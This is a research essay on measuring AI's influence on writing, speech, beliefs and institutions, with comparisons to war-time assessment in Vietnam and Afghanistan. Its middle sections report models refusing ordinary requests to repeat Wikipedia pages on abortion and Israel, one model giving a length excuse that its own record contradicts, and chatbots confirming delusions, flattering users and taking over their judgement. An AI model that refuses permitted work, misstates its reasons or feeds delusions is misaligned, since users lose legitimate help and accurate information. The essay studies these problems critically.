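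Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that shares in Italian companies more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. The gap is evidence of what investors expected the ban to cost, but it would also include the effect of any other news that affected the same companies that month.

Outages are shorter than bans but happen repeatedly, so a coincidence during any one of them matters less. In research described by Singapore Management University, share trading fell by roughly 10% of its average volume while ChatGPT was down. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) found a fall of 5.6% among ordinary investors. The first team checked that no other services had failed at the same times, and He's result held when days with company news or major economic announcements were excluded.

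These are good signs that people use ChatGPT when they trade. The same approach would be much less useful for measuring beliefs, because opinions persist after people lose access to a website. If chatbots had shifted average opinion by 2 points and 95% of the shift survived each week without access, a four-week ban that nobody evaded would undo less than 0.4 points, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

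### A writing tool that reached Australia late

A cleaner comparison comes from the petition site Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool on 2 October 2023, eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compares how petitions changed in each place. It estimates that AI wrote more than half of the petitions from users with access to the tool.

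| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
| Median reading level | Grade 8 | +1.5 grades |
| Average similarity between two petitions (−1 to 1) | 0.240 | +0.056, or 23% |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | Not given here | −2.5 points (plausible range −6.4 to +1.3) |

Independent raters judged the petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, but those petitions attracted no more support. Someone who judged the tool by the quality of its output would have expected it to succeed. The result also gives some reason to doubt that persuasive text necessarily persuades people outside an experiment.

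ChatGPT was available in all four countries, so the study measures the effect of adding a convenient built-in tool, not of AI in general. World events could also have affected the countries differently. The war in Gaza began five days after the launch, and Australia held a referendum on Indigenous representation the following week. But the rise in similarity was about the same size throughout the eleven weeks, and a burst of petitions about one event would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The countries had also followed parallel trends before the launch, and using New Zealand and India as extra comparisons gave consistent results.

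### Counting excess words

Most writers leave no record of whether they used AI, but researchers can estimate how many did by counting words that LLMs favour, such as "delve". According to Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?*, the idea came from pandemic research that compared deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The extra deaths showed the scale of the pandemic without anyone establishing the cause of each death.

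*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives a simple example with the word "these". Based on the trend from 2018 to 2022, the word should have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. If nothing else had changed, LLMs must have added it to at least 17 in every 100 abstracts.

The true number must be higher, because LLMs also edited some abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Of every 100 abstracts, 67 would not have contained the word, and 17 of those now do. LLMs must therefore have edited at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, of the 67, and more if they added the word only sometimes.

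In general, let *q* be the share of papers that contain a word, *h* the share that would have contained it without LLMs, *m* the share of LLM-assisted papers that contain it, and β the share of papers that are LLM-assisted. Then

*q* = (1 − β)*h* + β*m*, so β = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*).

Nobody can observe *m*, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). This lower bound is close to β when *m* is close to 1. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore count papers that contain at least one word from a long list, since nearly every LLM-assisted paper will include one. They treat the highest reliable bound as an estimate of β. In simulations where they knew the true share, the estimate was off by no more than two percentage points.

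### Estimates for papers, companies and speech

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers.

| Share with signs of LLM use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 89% includes any paper in which an LLM left a trace, so a paper with one paragraph polished by an LLM counts as much as one that a chatbot drafted. In passages of equal length, LLM use was about twice as common in discussion sections (68%) as in methods sections (32%). Holzwarth and colleagues cite a publisher's survey from mid-2025 in which over 70% of researchers said they used LLMs to help them write. The survey supports the estimate for that year because the two methods have different weaknesses.

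Estimates for companies are lower, but they measure something different. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that AI has modified around 15% of the text on two large press-release services. The method also gave 2% to 3% for text written before ChatGPT existed, so a little of the 15% is probably error. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) puts LinkedIn job advertisements at about 3%, barely above the 1.8% the method gave for a set of consumer complaints containing no AI text. The same work finds that AI use in press releases from United Nations member states varied by region.

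Researchers make these estimates by comparing published text with samples they had an LLM write, so the results depend on which model and instructions they chose. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two such studies of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024, one estimating that 35% involved LLMs and the other 18%.

Unscripted speech is a harder test of AI's influence on language than writing, because a speaker cannot paste in a chatbot's words. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examined 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts and found a moderate rise in the use of LLM-associated words after 2022, but no consistent change in the use of their synonyms. It does not settle whether AI caused the rise.

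Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues make a stronger case in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since updated with podcasts up to April 2026). They analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had labelled spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they built a comparison from a blend of other words whose popularity had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than the comparison predicted. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common.

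They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a break, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that chatbots can change how people speak, at least for a few minutes, which makes them a more plausible cause of the change in podcasts.

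### Convergence of style

Change.org petitions became more alike when people gained access to the tool, and academic English seems to be converging too. In 2025, an estimated 72% of biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers showed signs of LLM use, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. Before 2023, papers from the first group used LLM-favoured words much less often than papers from the second, but Holzwarth and colleagues found that the rates were very similar by 2025.

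Something similar may be happening across languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) finds that chatbots overuse words for the same ideas, such as "emphasize" and "innovative", in many unrelated languages. In most of the languages, these words became more common in news writing after ChatGPT's release, but matched comparison words did not. The study describes this evidence as correlational.

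Convergence in style has benefits, and it can happen without convergence in views. A Korean researcher whose English now reads like a British colleague's may get a fairer hearing from reviewers. Two petitions could share a structure and vocabulary while demanding opposite things.

### Why new wording is not a new belief

A scientist who accepts "showcase" in place of "show" has changed only the wording of a sentence. Even the podcast evidence shows only that speakers have taken up some of ChatGPT's vocabulary. People can start saying "meticulous" without agreeing with anything a chatbot has told them, and they can also change their minds about immigration without using any new words.

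Political vocabulary has the same problem, though it seems closer to belief. The Reddit study treats "death tax" as more conservative than "estate tax". If a user asks an LLM to tidy up a comment and the LLM swaps one for the other, the comment's score will change even though the user's view of the tax has not. Wang and colleagues accept this limit and describe their results as changes in what people posted, not in what they believed. Researchers would have to survey the same users to find out whether their beliefs had changed too.

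More partisan comments could still influence the forum's readers even if the people who posted them had not changed their minds, but researchers would have to measure that effect in the readers.

### Models and writers adapt

The excess-word method was easiest to use in the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release, when one model with distinctive habits dominated the market. Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and later fell to 15% below its expected level in science and technology shows. By then people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues found that "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common, so an analyst who tracked only "delve" would wrongly conclude that AI's influence had vanished.

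Writers lower the estimate of LLM use when they remove telltale words from AI-written text, and raise it when they pick up those words and use them without an LLM's help, so the supposed lower bound can be too high. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which applies the method to Korean, cites the argument that word changes are not a calibrated measure of how many people use LLMs.

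An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 98% of papers contain at least one word from the list, and researchers think 82% would have without LLMs. The estimate is then (0.98 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 89%.

| Papers that would contain a listed word without LLM help | Estimated LLM use |
|---|---|
| 82% | 89% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 60% |

The conclusion that most papers involve LLMs would still hold if people's own vocabulary had changed moderately, but the exact figure depends heavily on a number that nobody can check. Holzwarth and colleagues think such changes have been smaller and slower than the effects of direct editing. They also acknowledge that extrapolating from the years before ChatGPT becomes less reliable as time passes. Researchers can update the list of words whenever the models change, but 2022 remains the last year they could observe how people wrote without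 ChatGPT.

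## Usage records and repeated tests of AI models

Words that appear unusually often in published text give only limited evidence of AI use. AI companies have a much fuller record because they hold the conversations themselves. Outsiders can also ask a model the same questions every week and save its answers. Both sources produce a great deal of data, but American assessors in Afghanistan also had a great deal of data, and their metrics failed.

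In 2009 somebody offered a scholar of wartime assessment a hard drive with 47 terabytes of "metrics" on the Afghan war. Mark Stout of Johns Hopkins University heard this from the scholar at a conference and retells it in War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?*. He complains that the military had come to love numbers such as munitions used, money spent on development and the share of the country with electricity, but still did not understand what was going on after collecting them.

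### Collecting too much and too little

In the *Naval War College Review*, Downes-Martin describes two mistakes in choosing metrics. First, some assessment staffs told him they collected every metric they could think of "just in case", so that they could later change the question without changing what they collected. Higher headquarters added to the load by ordering long lists of numbers. Second, subject experts tried to shorten the lists by brainstorming. Downes-Martin doubted this would help, because brainstorming had produced the lists and nobody knew whether they included the right measures.

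Other staffs dropped the metrics that would be hard or impossible to collect, without asking whether they mattered. Downes-Martin thought this was worse because commanders never learned that anything was missing.

Together, the two mistakes lead a staff to count its activities instead of measuring their effects. A unit logs each patrol, shell and payment as it works. Finding out what they achieved takes a separate effort, such as a survey in a dangerous district, which an overworked staff drops.

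Stout argues that more data helps answer factual questions, such as where an enemy leader is hiding. He thinks it helps much less in judging whether a war is being won, which depends on what both sides do next. Data is better suited to measuring AI influence than to judging a war, because whether a group of people changed their minds last year is a factual question. However, chatbot logs may not contain the answer to it.

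### How AI models read conversations

Running a chatbot produces logs, so a company that wants to study influence will naturally start with them. Staff cannot read millions of private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's solution, a system in which AI models read the conversations and people see only summaries. The company now calls the system Anthropic Insights.

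Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how a researcher can study Claude usage. The researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as whether the chatbot pushed back at any point, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample. The system counts the multiple-choice answers and groups similar open-ended answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The system drops any group with too few conversations or users, and the researcher receives only the counts and descriptions.

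The wording of a question matters a great deal, because Claude will answer even when the conversation contains no evidence. Anthropic gives the example of asking about each user's attitude to running. Claude might infer that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is sedentary. Similarly, if a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will report a problem in almost all of them unless "nothing" is a permitted answer. Claude's descriptions also tend to assume the worst, partly because its instructions favour clear statements of harm.

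These errors are hard to catch when nobody can compare the summaries with the conversations. The best check is to compare the results with answers that researchers already know from another source. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports one such check by METR, in which Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would take correlated with times from an earlier study of developers. Nobody has a similar set of known answers for whether a user was losing touch with reality.

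AI raters are probably most dependable when identifying what a conversation is about. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in the run-up to the elections.

| Subject | Share of US conversations |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Requests that broke the company's election rules | 0.002% |

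The third row represents at most about 25 conversations. Few people asked Claude how to vote, which is reassuring, but more asked where candidates stood on an issue, and the answer to that could affect a vote just as much. A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of users, since someone who has 200 conversations in a year would, on average, have one about elections.

### Emotional reliance and ceded judgement

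*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in conversations. Most sampled users treated ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way, but a small group of heavy users often showed such cues.

The researchers also ran a 28-day trial in which they varied the model and the instructions for using it. Participants who used the chatbot for longer, or who were lonely at the start, had worse well-being at the end. The trial did not assign people to use the chatbot more or less, so it provides only weak evidence that longer use lowered well-being. People who were already struggling may have talked to it more.

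In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of users handing over judgement to a chatbot, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for ones in which the chatbot could distort the user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that should depend on the user's own values.

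A small Claude model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each count. A conversation would rate as severe if the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or if the user told it, "I only trust your ethical guidance".

| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
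|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Any moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Any moderate or severe potential, in conversations about software | Below 1% |

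Most of these rows measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's power over a patient, which can do harm but usually doesn't. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Some users sent a romantic message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues say these rates are probably a lower bound, since many people who regret such a message will never tell the chatbot. That is reasonable if the classifier rarely flags harm that didn't happen.

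Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. Within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A rater that answered "mild" every time would meet it on every conversation except the severe ones, which matter most here. As with the hamlet grades, the figure needs a comparison with chance. They also warn against treating their rates as precise.

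To look for a trend, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because the company keeps those longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those topics.

The people who give ratings may have changed, though. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If better models eliminate 300 of those complaints, the worrying share rises from 5% to 7.1%, even though the number of worrying conversations is still 50. Sharma and colleagues consider this and several other explanations, including that users have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, but do not choose between them.

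Users gave the worrying conversations more thumbs up than average, including when there were signs that they had come to believe something false. A company that relied on ratings to find this problem would miss it, and training models to earn good ratings could make it worse.

### Rare events and false alarms

Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% comes to about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, the same rate would produce 760,000 such conversations a week.

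The number of people that involves is much harder to estimate. If every conversation carried the same independent risk, someone with 500 conversations a year would have about a 32% chance of at least one severe case that year. If most cases came from a small group who returned to the same delusion every day, far fewer people would be affected, but each would be much worse off. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they cannot tell which pattern is closer to the truth. Given the heavy users in the ChatGPT study, some concentration seems likely.

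The same scale also increases the number of mistakes. Suppose that, among a billion users, one in 10,000 (100,000 people) has developed a delusion with a chatbot's help. A classifier that correctly flags 90% of them will also wrongly flag some of the other 999.9 million users.

| False-positive rate | Users wrongly flagged | Users correctly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
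| 1% | 9,999,000 | 90,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 999,900 | 90,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99,990 | 90,000 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 9,999 | 90,000 | 90% |

Even if a classifier is right about 99.9% of healthy users, eleven out of twelve of its flags would be wrong. Counting every flagged user as affected would overestimate the number of affected people about elevenfold.

If the classifier wrongly rated 0.05% of ordinary conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the 0.076% it rated severe would be mistakes. A human check of a few thousand conversations could not rule that out. To show that false alarms occur in fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary conversations, people would have to check about 30,000 such conversations and find no false alarms.

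Checking the flagged conversations would take far less work. The 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, and reading a few hundred of them would show roughly what share were genuine. But these are some of the most private conversations in the sample, and the system exists so that nobody has to read them. Researchers could ask users for permission, although people with delusions may be the least likely to give it.

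### Asking models the same questions again and again

Outsiders can study a model's answers without seeing anyone's conversations. Metaxa and Engler want researchers to do this continuously, and give four reasons why a single test is not enough. LLMs are dynamic, because companies adjust them and chatbots that search the web draw on whatever is online at the time. Their answers are ephemeral, since an AI summary in a search engine disappears when the user closes the page. They are embedded in larger products, whose filters can block or alter what the model writes. They are increasingly personalised, as ChatGPT and most of its rivals now store facts about each user.

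*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes Metaxa's system, AI Watchman. The team chose 421 topics, mostly from the research subjects of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They saved fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about these topics. Every two weeks the system tells each model to repeat the text of each page and records whether the model refuses. Because the text never changes, any change in refusals must come from the model, the software around it or chance.

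Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for the older GPT-4.1. Differences between companies were much larger on some subjects. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused about 31% of pages on topics censored in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

Two sudden changes attracted the most attention. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, during the war in Gaza, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, as Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. OpenAI had not announced either change.

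The percentages make these shifts look larger than they were. The team collected no more than ten pages per topic, so the rise for Israel involved about four pages and the rise for abortion involved two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

Chance could explain some of this, because the system sent only one request about each page per round. The team therefore repeated several requests 100 times with GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had also risen.

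| Wikipedia page | In the regular rounds | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88, and the model evaded the other 12 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

The result for "Abortion" is good evidence that something had changed, because a model that never repeats a page in 100 attempts is unlikely to have repeated it in earlier rounds by chance. The result for "Anti-abortion movements" shows the weakness of making only one request per round. A model that refuses a page 75% of the time will still repeat it in one round out of four on average, so its behavior can appear to reverse suddenly when it hasn't changed.

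Metaxa and Engler now recommend 15 to 25 repeats. If a model refuses a page half the time, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish "nearly always" from "nearly never", but not to track gradual change on a single page. Repeating every page 20 times would require 62,420 requests per model per round, and a single pass already takes about ten days.

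### What caused the refusals

Even a well-measured change does not show why the model changed. Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about OpenAI's reasons, and Metaxa and Engler accept that such findings "cannot prove a definitive causal link".

That caution is justified. GPT-5 did not become more restrictive about Israel when GPT-4.1 did. A new OpenAI policy would probably have affected both models, though the company might have been testing one on a single model. Metaxa and Engler also report that GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to normal a week later. AI Watchman follows 52 categories across several models, and some political dispute is in the news in any given fortnight, so researchers who look for a matching event after they see a spike will often find one.

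The reasons stated in models' refusals are also inconclusive. GPT-4.1 cited the text's length in about 70% of its refusals, including one to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China. That page was long, but the model had repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

Researchers could run a more convincing test by predicting changes in advance. If they believed that pending legislation made models more cautious, they could list the bills due for a vote in the next six months and the pages each bill should affect, then compare refusals on those pages with refusals on the rest.

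AI Watchman also tests an artificial task. Few people ask a chatbot to recite Wikipedia, and a model that refuses to do so might still answer an ordinary question about abortion. The system partly accounts for models being embedded in products, because it combines OpenAI's models with the company's separate content filter to imitate ChatGPT. It doesn't account for personalisation, because its requests include no personal history. Its results therefore describe the answers given to users without a history, and there are fewer of these users every year.

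### Exposure and output are not belief

Together, logs and repeated tests could measure exposure well. Logs would show how many people asked about abortion in September, and tests would show how the model handled the subject that month. Neither would show what those people came to think. Some people the chatbot refused will have found the information elsewhere within a minute, and others may have concluded that the subject was dangerous.

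Conversations occasionally contain evidence of what users believe, as when a user says that Claude changed their mind. But users who say this are unlikely to be typical, so researchers still need surveys or trials.

The published log studies also provide little evidence about institutions. Anthropic left business customers' conversations out of the data it shared with researchers, so a ministry that drafted all its regulations with Claude on a business account would not appear in those data.

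### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram studies

Outsiders can study a company's usage logs only if the company agrees. The best-known precedent is the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, in which Meta worked with university researchers. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the researchers had the final say over the papers.

In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some consenting users from Meta's algorithmically ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the election. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

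Facebook had changed its ranking during the experiment as part of temporary emergency measures to limit false claims about voter fraud. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in a letter to *Science*, which had published the experiment, that these measures had reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, so readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues replied that they had acknowledged a different algorithm might have produced different results.

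Random assignment made the comparison between the two feeds fair for those three months, but the result may not apply to the algorithm people used before and afterwards. The study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, considered the research sound but described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

A similar study of a chatbot would face this problem constantly because companies revise their models so often. Outside monitors could detect a change partway through a trial by repeatedly asking the model the same set of questions, even if the company never mentions the change.

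### Access and privacy

Metaxa and Engler conclude from two decades of social media research that outsiders cannot rely on companies to provide data. Companies can also withdraw access they once gave, as Meta did in 2024 when it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers had used to follow public posts.

Anthropic's pilot is a partial answer. In spring 2026 it let teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but not for whether they reflected well on the company. The Stanford team found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted, which should be weighed against the cases where people ceded their judgement.

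Anthropic chose partners with whom it already had a relationship. The researchers never saw a Claude conversation and had to test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that contains more casual and creative use than Claude traffic does. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

The argument for these restrictions is serious. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and most do not expect strangers to study what they wrote. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they could not. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows that such summaries can leak personal facts, and disputes that the audit rules this out.

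Stronger privacy protection makes diffuse influence harder to study. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users in any group it reports. A pattern found in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, so a minimum of 50 users would hide it. Each study also draws a new random sample, which makes it harder to identify anyone by combining results but prevents researchers from following the same person from year to year.

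## Case studies and written assessments of institutions

Chatbot logs and opinion surveys provide little evidence about institutions. A pollster can ask people what they think about immigration, but how well a court or village council works depends on what many people do together, often out of public view. An institution can also keep its building, budget and staff list long after it has stopped doing its job.

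### Staff who existed on paper

*Learning from the Struggle to Assess Counterinsurgency and Stabilization Operations in Afghanistan* (White, 2017) lists the measures that American assessors accepted as evidence of good governance, including the numbers of government posts filled, officials trained and people who voted. All three could rise in a district whose officials took bribes or lived in Kabul instead of the district.

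The army and police had the same problem. In January 2016 the head of Helmand's provincial council told the Associated Press that about 40% of the security forces registered in the province did not exist. Checkpoints that should have had 20 soldiers had eight or ten, he said, because some men with important relatives drew a salary without doing the job. The 40% was one politician's estimate. Auditors could not have found the problem from the payroll alone, because the missing men were listed on it, so somebody had to count the soldiers at the checkpoints.

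American agencies had few people to send. SIGAR calculates that at one point in 2011 the US development agency, USAID, would have had to station nearly its entire overseas workforce in Afghanistan to match the government's average ratio of dollars to contracting officers.

### Village government during the calm

By 1971 the South Vietnamese countryside was quieter than it had been for years. The British embassy called 1971 a "good year", and by 1972 the Hamlet Evaluation System rated more than 90% of the countryside as pacified. *Implementing the Village System*, a history of the American effort to build up local government, compares this calm with what people found inside the villages.

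| Programme | On paper | In the villages |
|---|---|---|
| Elected village governments | All but 66 of 2,162 villages had one in residence by January 1972 | Province and district chiefs kept control of the militia and much of the money |
| People's Self-Defence Force, a village militia | 3.5 million members by 1972 | Many joined to avoid the army, and only about half of the million assigned to fight had weapons |
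| Village Self-Development, which gave grants to groups of villagers | Villagers proposed projects and their council chose among them | In late 1969, about 14% of people surveyed in the two southern regions thought residents decided |
| Land to the Tiller, a land reform | 375,250 people had legal title to new land by the end of 1971 | Surveys in the Mekong Delta found that villagers knew about the reform and valued it |

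The South Vietnamese government's own inspectors gathered some of the most revealing evidence. They entered villages incognito, without Americans, and asked dozens or hundreds of residents about a single subject such as tax, the draft or corruption. In Quang Ngai province, only 20% of respondents had heard of the development grants, which local officials were spending as they liked. In Ba Xuyen, 15 of 68 people were willing to join the army or have a relative join.

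Several of these reports date from after North Vietnam's offensive in the spring of 1972, when the government was drafting more men, so they may exaggerate how resentful villagers had been during the quiet years. Inspectors from Saigon may also have found it easy to blame provincial officials. But the surveys on development grants began in 1969, and a joint American and Vietnamese team that visited four provinces in mid-1970 called the villagers' groups "largely paper exercises". The favourable findings on land reform also suggest that villagers did not simply complain about everything.

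The calm had more than one possible explanation. A communist leader in the Mekong Delta told his superiors that more than half the militia posts in his zone were secretly in contact with his side. He had reasons to exaggerate, but such an arrangement would have made a district look peaceful without winning the government any support.

Finding the fault did not ensure that anyone would fix it. The inspector in Quang Ngai recommended that the provincial government explain the grants to villagers, although provincial officials were among those profiting from the programme.

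### Judgements that keep their context

RAND analyst Ben Connable argues in the NATO collection edited by Williams and colleagues that American headquarters in Vietnam had better evidence than its scores and made little use of it. Advisers in each province wrote detailed reports, but headquarters rarely worked them into its overall assessment, and in 1969 it limited each report to four pages.

Connable's example is the report from Phong Dinh province for February 1968, just after the Tet Offensive began. It described serious threats to the campaign and recommended ways to deal with them. The people writing it could report what they knew and admit what they didn't, so they had less reason to invent things than an adviser who had to complete a worksheet on every hamlet.

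Written assessments can be as uninformative as numerical scores. General Westmoreland's assessment for September 1967 described the morale of South Vietnamese units in one region as good, without giving evidence or explaining what "good" meant. Connable complains that such reports generally lacked sources and estimates of accuracy.

In his alternative, contextual assessment, the people closest to events write down their judgement, the basis for it and how confident they are. The next level up adds its own view and passes both on without turning either into a score.

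Suppose an adviser writes that a clinic now opens three mornings a week, that he has seen it open twice, and that two mothers told him the nurse sells medicine that should be free. He is confident about the hours but unsure about the nurse. The district office adds that two other clinics with the same supplier have had similar complaints. A grade of C for health care would hide the possible theft, the doubt about it and the link to the supplier. In Strategic Studies Quarterly, a reviewer of Connable's book compares compiling national totals to mixing colours, which always produces brown.

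NATO's headquarters in Kabul moved some way towards written assessment in 2012, after General John Allen asked for a "revolutionary" change in October 2011. Staff answered strategic questions in prose and judged eight essential tasks against set standards, explaining their judgements in writing. Jonathan Schroden, who helped design the system, reports that each of the first five rounds led senior leaders to take action. This is evidence that commanders used the assessments, though not that the judgements in them were correct. Connable found no such evidence of use for the previous system, which none of the roughly 300 NATO officials interviewed by RAND called useful for making decisions. The new judgements came largely from the commands running the campaign, and some critics objected that those commands were assessing their own work.

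### Signs that residents choose

In a contextual assessment, an outsider still decides what matters. Roger Mac Ginty, a professor of peace studies, grew up in a town in Northern Ireland where his father kept a shop. Bombs broke the shop window so often in the 1970s that his father replaced the glass with wood, as did the other shopkeepers in the street. Some years later they all went back to glass. Mac Ginty doubts that official statistics on bombings or unemployment would have captured the confidence behind that decision.

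He and his colleagues built a method around such signs, which they call Everyday Peace Indicators. His chapter in the NATO collection sets out seven steps:

1. Local organisations choose communities they can reach safely.
2. Focus groups of residents suggest signs of peace or change.
3. The organisations turn the suggestions into a questionnaire.
4. They put it to the wider community, in person and by mobile phone.
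5. They report the results back to residents.
6. They translate the results for the researchers.
7. They repeat the exercise six months later.

Residents might suggest tracking whether the post arrives more reliably, or whether people have started adopting stray dogs, which could mean that food is more plentiful. The method still produces numbers, but residents decide what to count.

Mac Ginty's chapter explains why the method is attractive but doesn't show that it works, because he was describing a plan, with trials due to begin in four African countries in July 2013. He expects some trouble from local strongmen who want everyone to repeat one version of events. The signs can also be ambiguous. Shopkeepers might go back to glass because an insurer has started offering cover again, which may or may not mean that the street is safer, so a researcher would have to ask them why they changed.

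From 2009, American troops and aid workers in Helmand, Afghanistan, had tried something similar, asking villagers what their most important problems were, who could solve them and what should be done first. White found that many staff thought the approach useful, but that neither it nor any of the other new frameworks was ever used as designed. Staff changed too often, and organisations working in the same area used different methods. Written assessment would be just as vulnerable to both problems.

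### Objections to written assessment

A minister who has money to help only five of fifty courts needs to compare them, and can't do that with fifty essays about different things. Mac Ginty accepts that his indicators limit comparison between districts, but replies that districts really do differ and that he wants to add to existing surveys, not replace them. Assessors can also ask everyone a few common questions and leave the rest open, much as the Kabul headquarters did with its standards. The objection is strongest when someone has to divide up a budget. It matters less when assessing whether a particular court still works, because it is better to compare that court with its own past than with other courts.

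Written reports also make selective quotation easy. Someone who wants good news can usually find a cheerful paragraph, and a vivid story may persuade readers more than it should. But people select numbers too. Congressman Paul McCloskey recalled that, when he visited Westmoreland's headquarters, officers showed him only favourable trends, in every category. He also saw a manual telling staff to give visiting members of Congress only facts that reflected well on the command. Passing the original reports upward at least lets a suspicious reader see what a quotation left out, whereas a reader who receives only a grade of C cannot recover details such as the clinic.

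Reading every report takes time, though less than it sounds. South Vietnam had 44 provinces, so with the four-page limit the advisers' reports came to at most 176 pages a month. A few staff officers could read all of them, and a general could read the five most worrying ones. The same approach would not have worked for 12,000 hamlets. Connable himself thinks numbers were useful to commanders in the Second World War, when they had clear objectives and could measure progress towards them.

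### Seven ways AI might weaken institutions

Assessors of AI's effects also need some idea of what to look for. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a Toronto-led working draft from March 2026 by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop. Citizens send in votes, complaints and evidence, institutions turn these into decisions, and the public learns of the decisions and responds. The draft lists seven ways AI could break the loop.

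| Failure mode | What the draft offers as evidence | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation: public debate contains fewer ways of framing an issue | Models' answers contain less variety of ideas than people's | That debate across a country has narrowed |
| Belief reinforcement: chatbots harden what each user already thinks | Models flatter users and adapt to their politics | That users' views become harder to change over the years |
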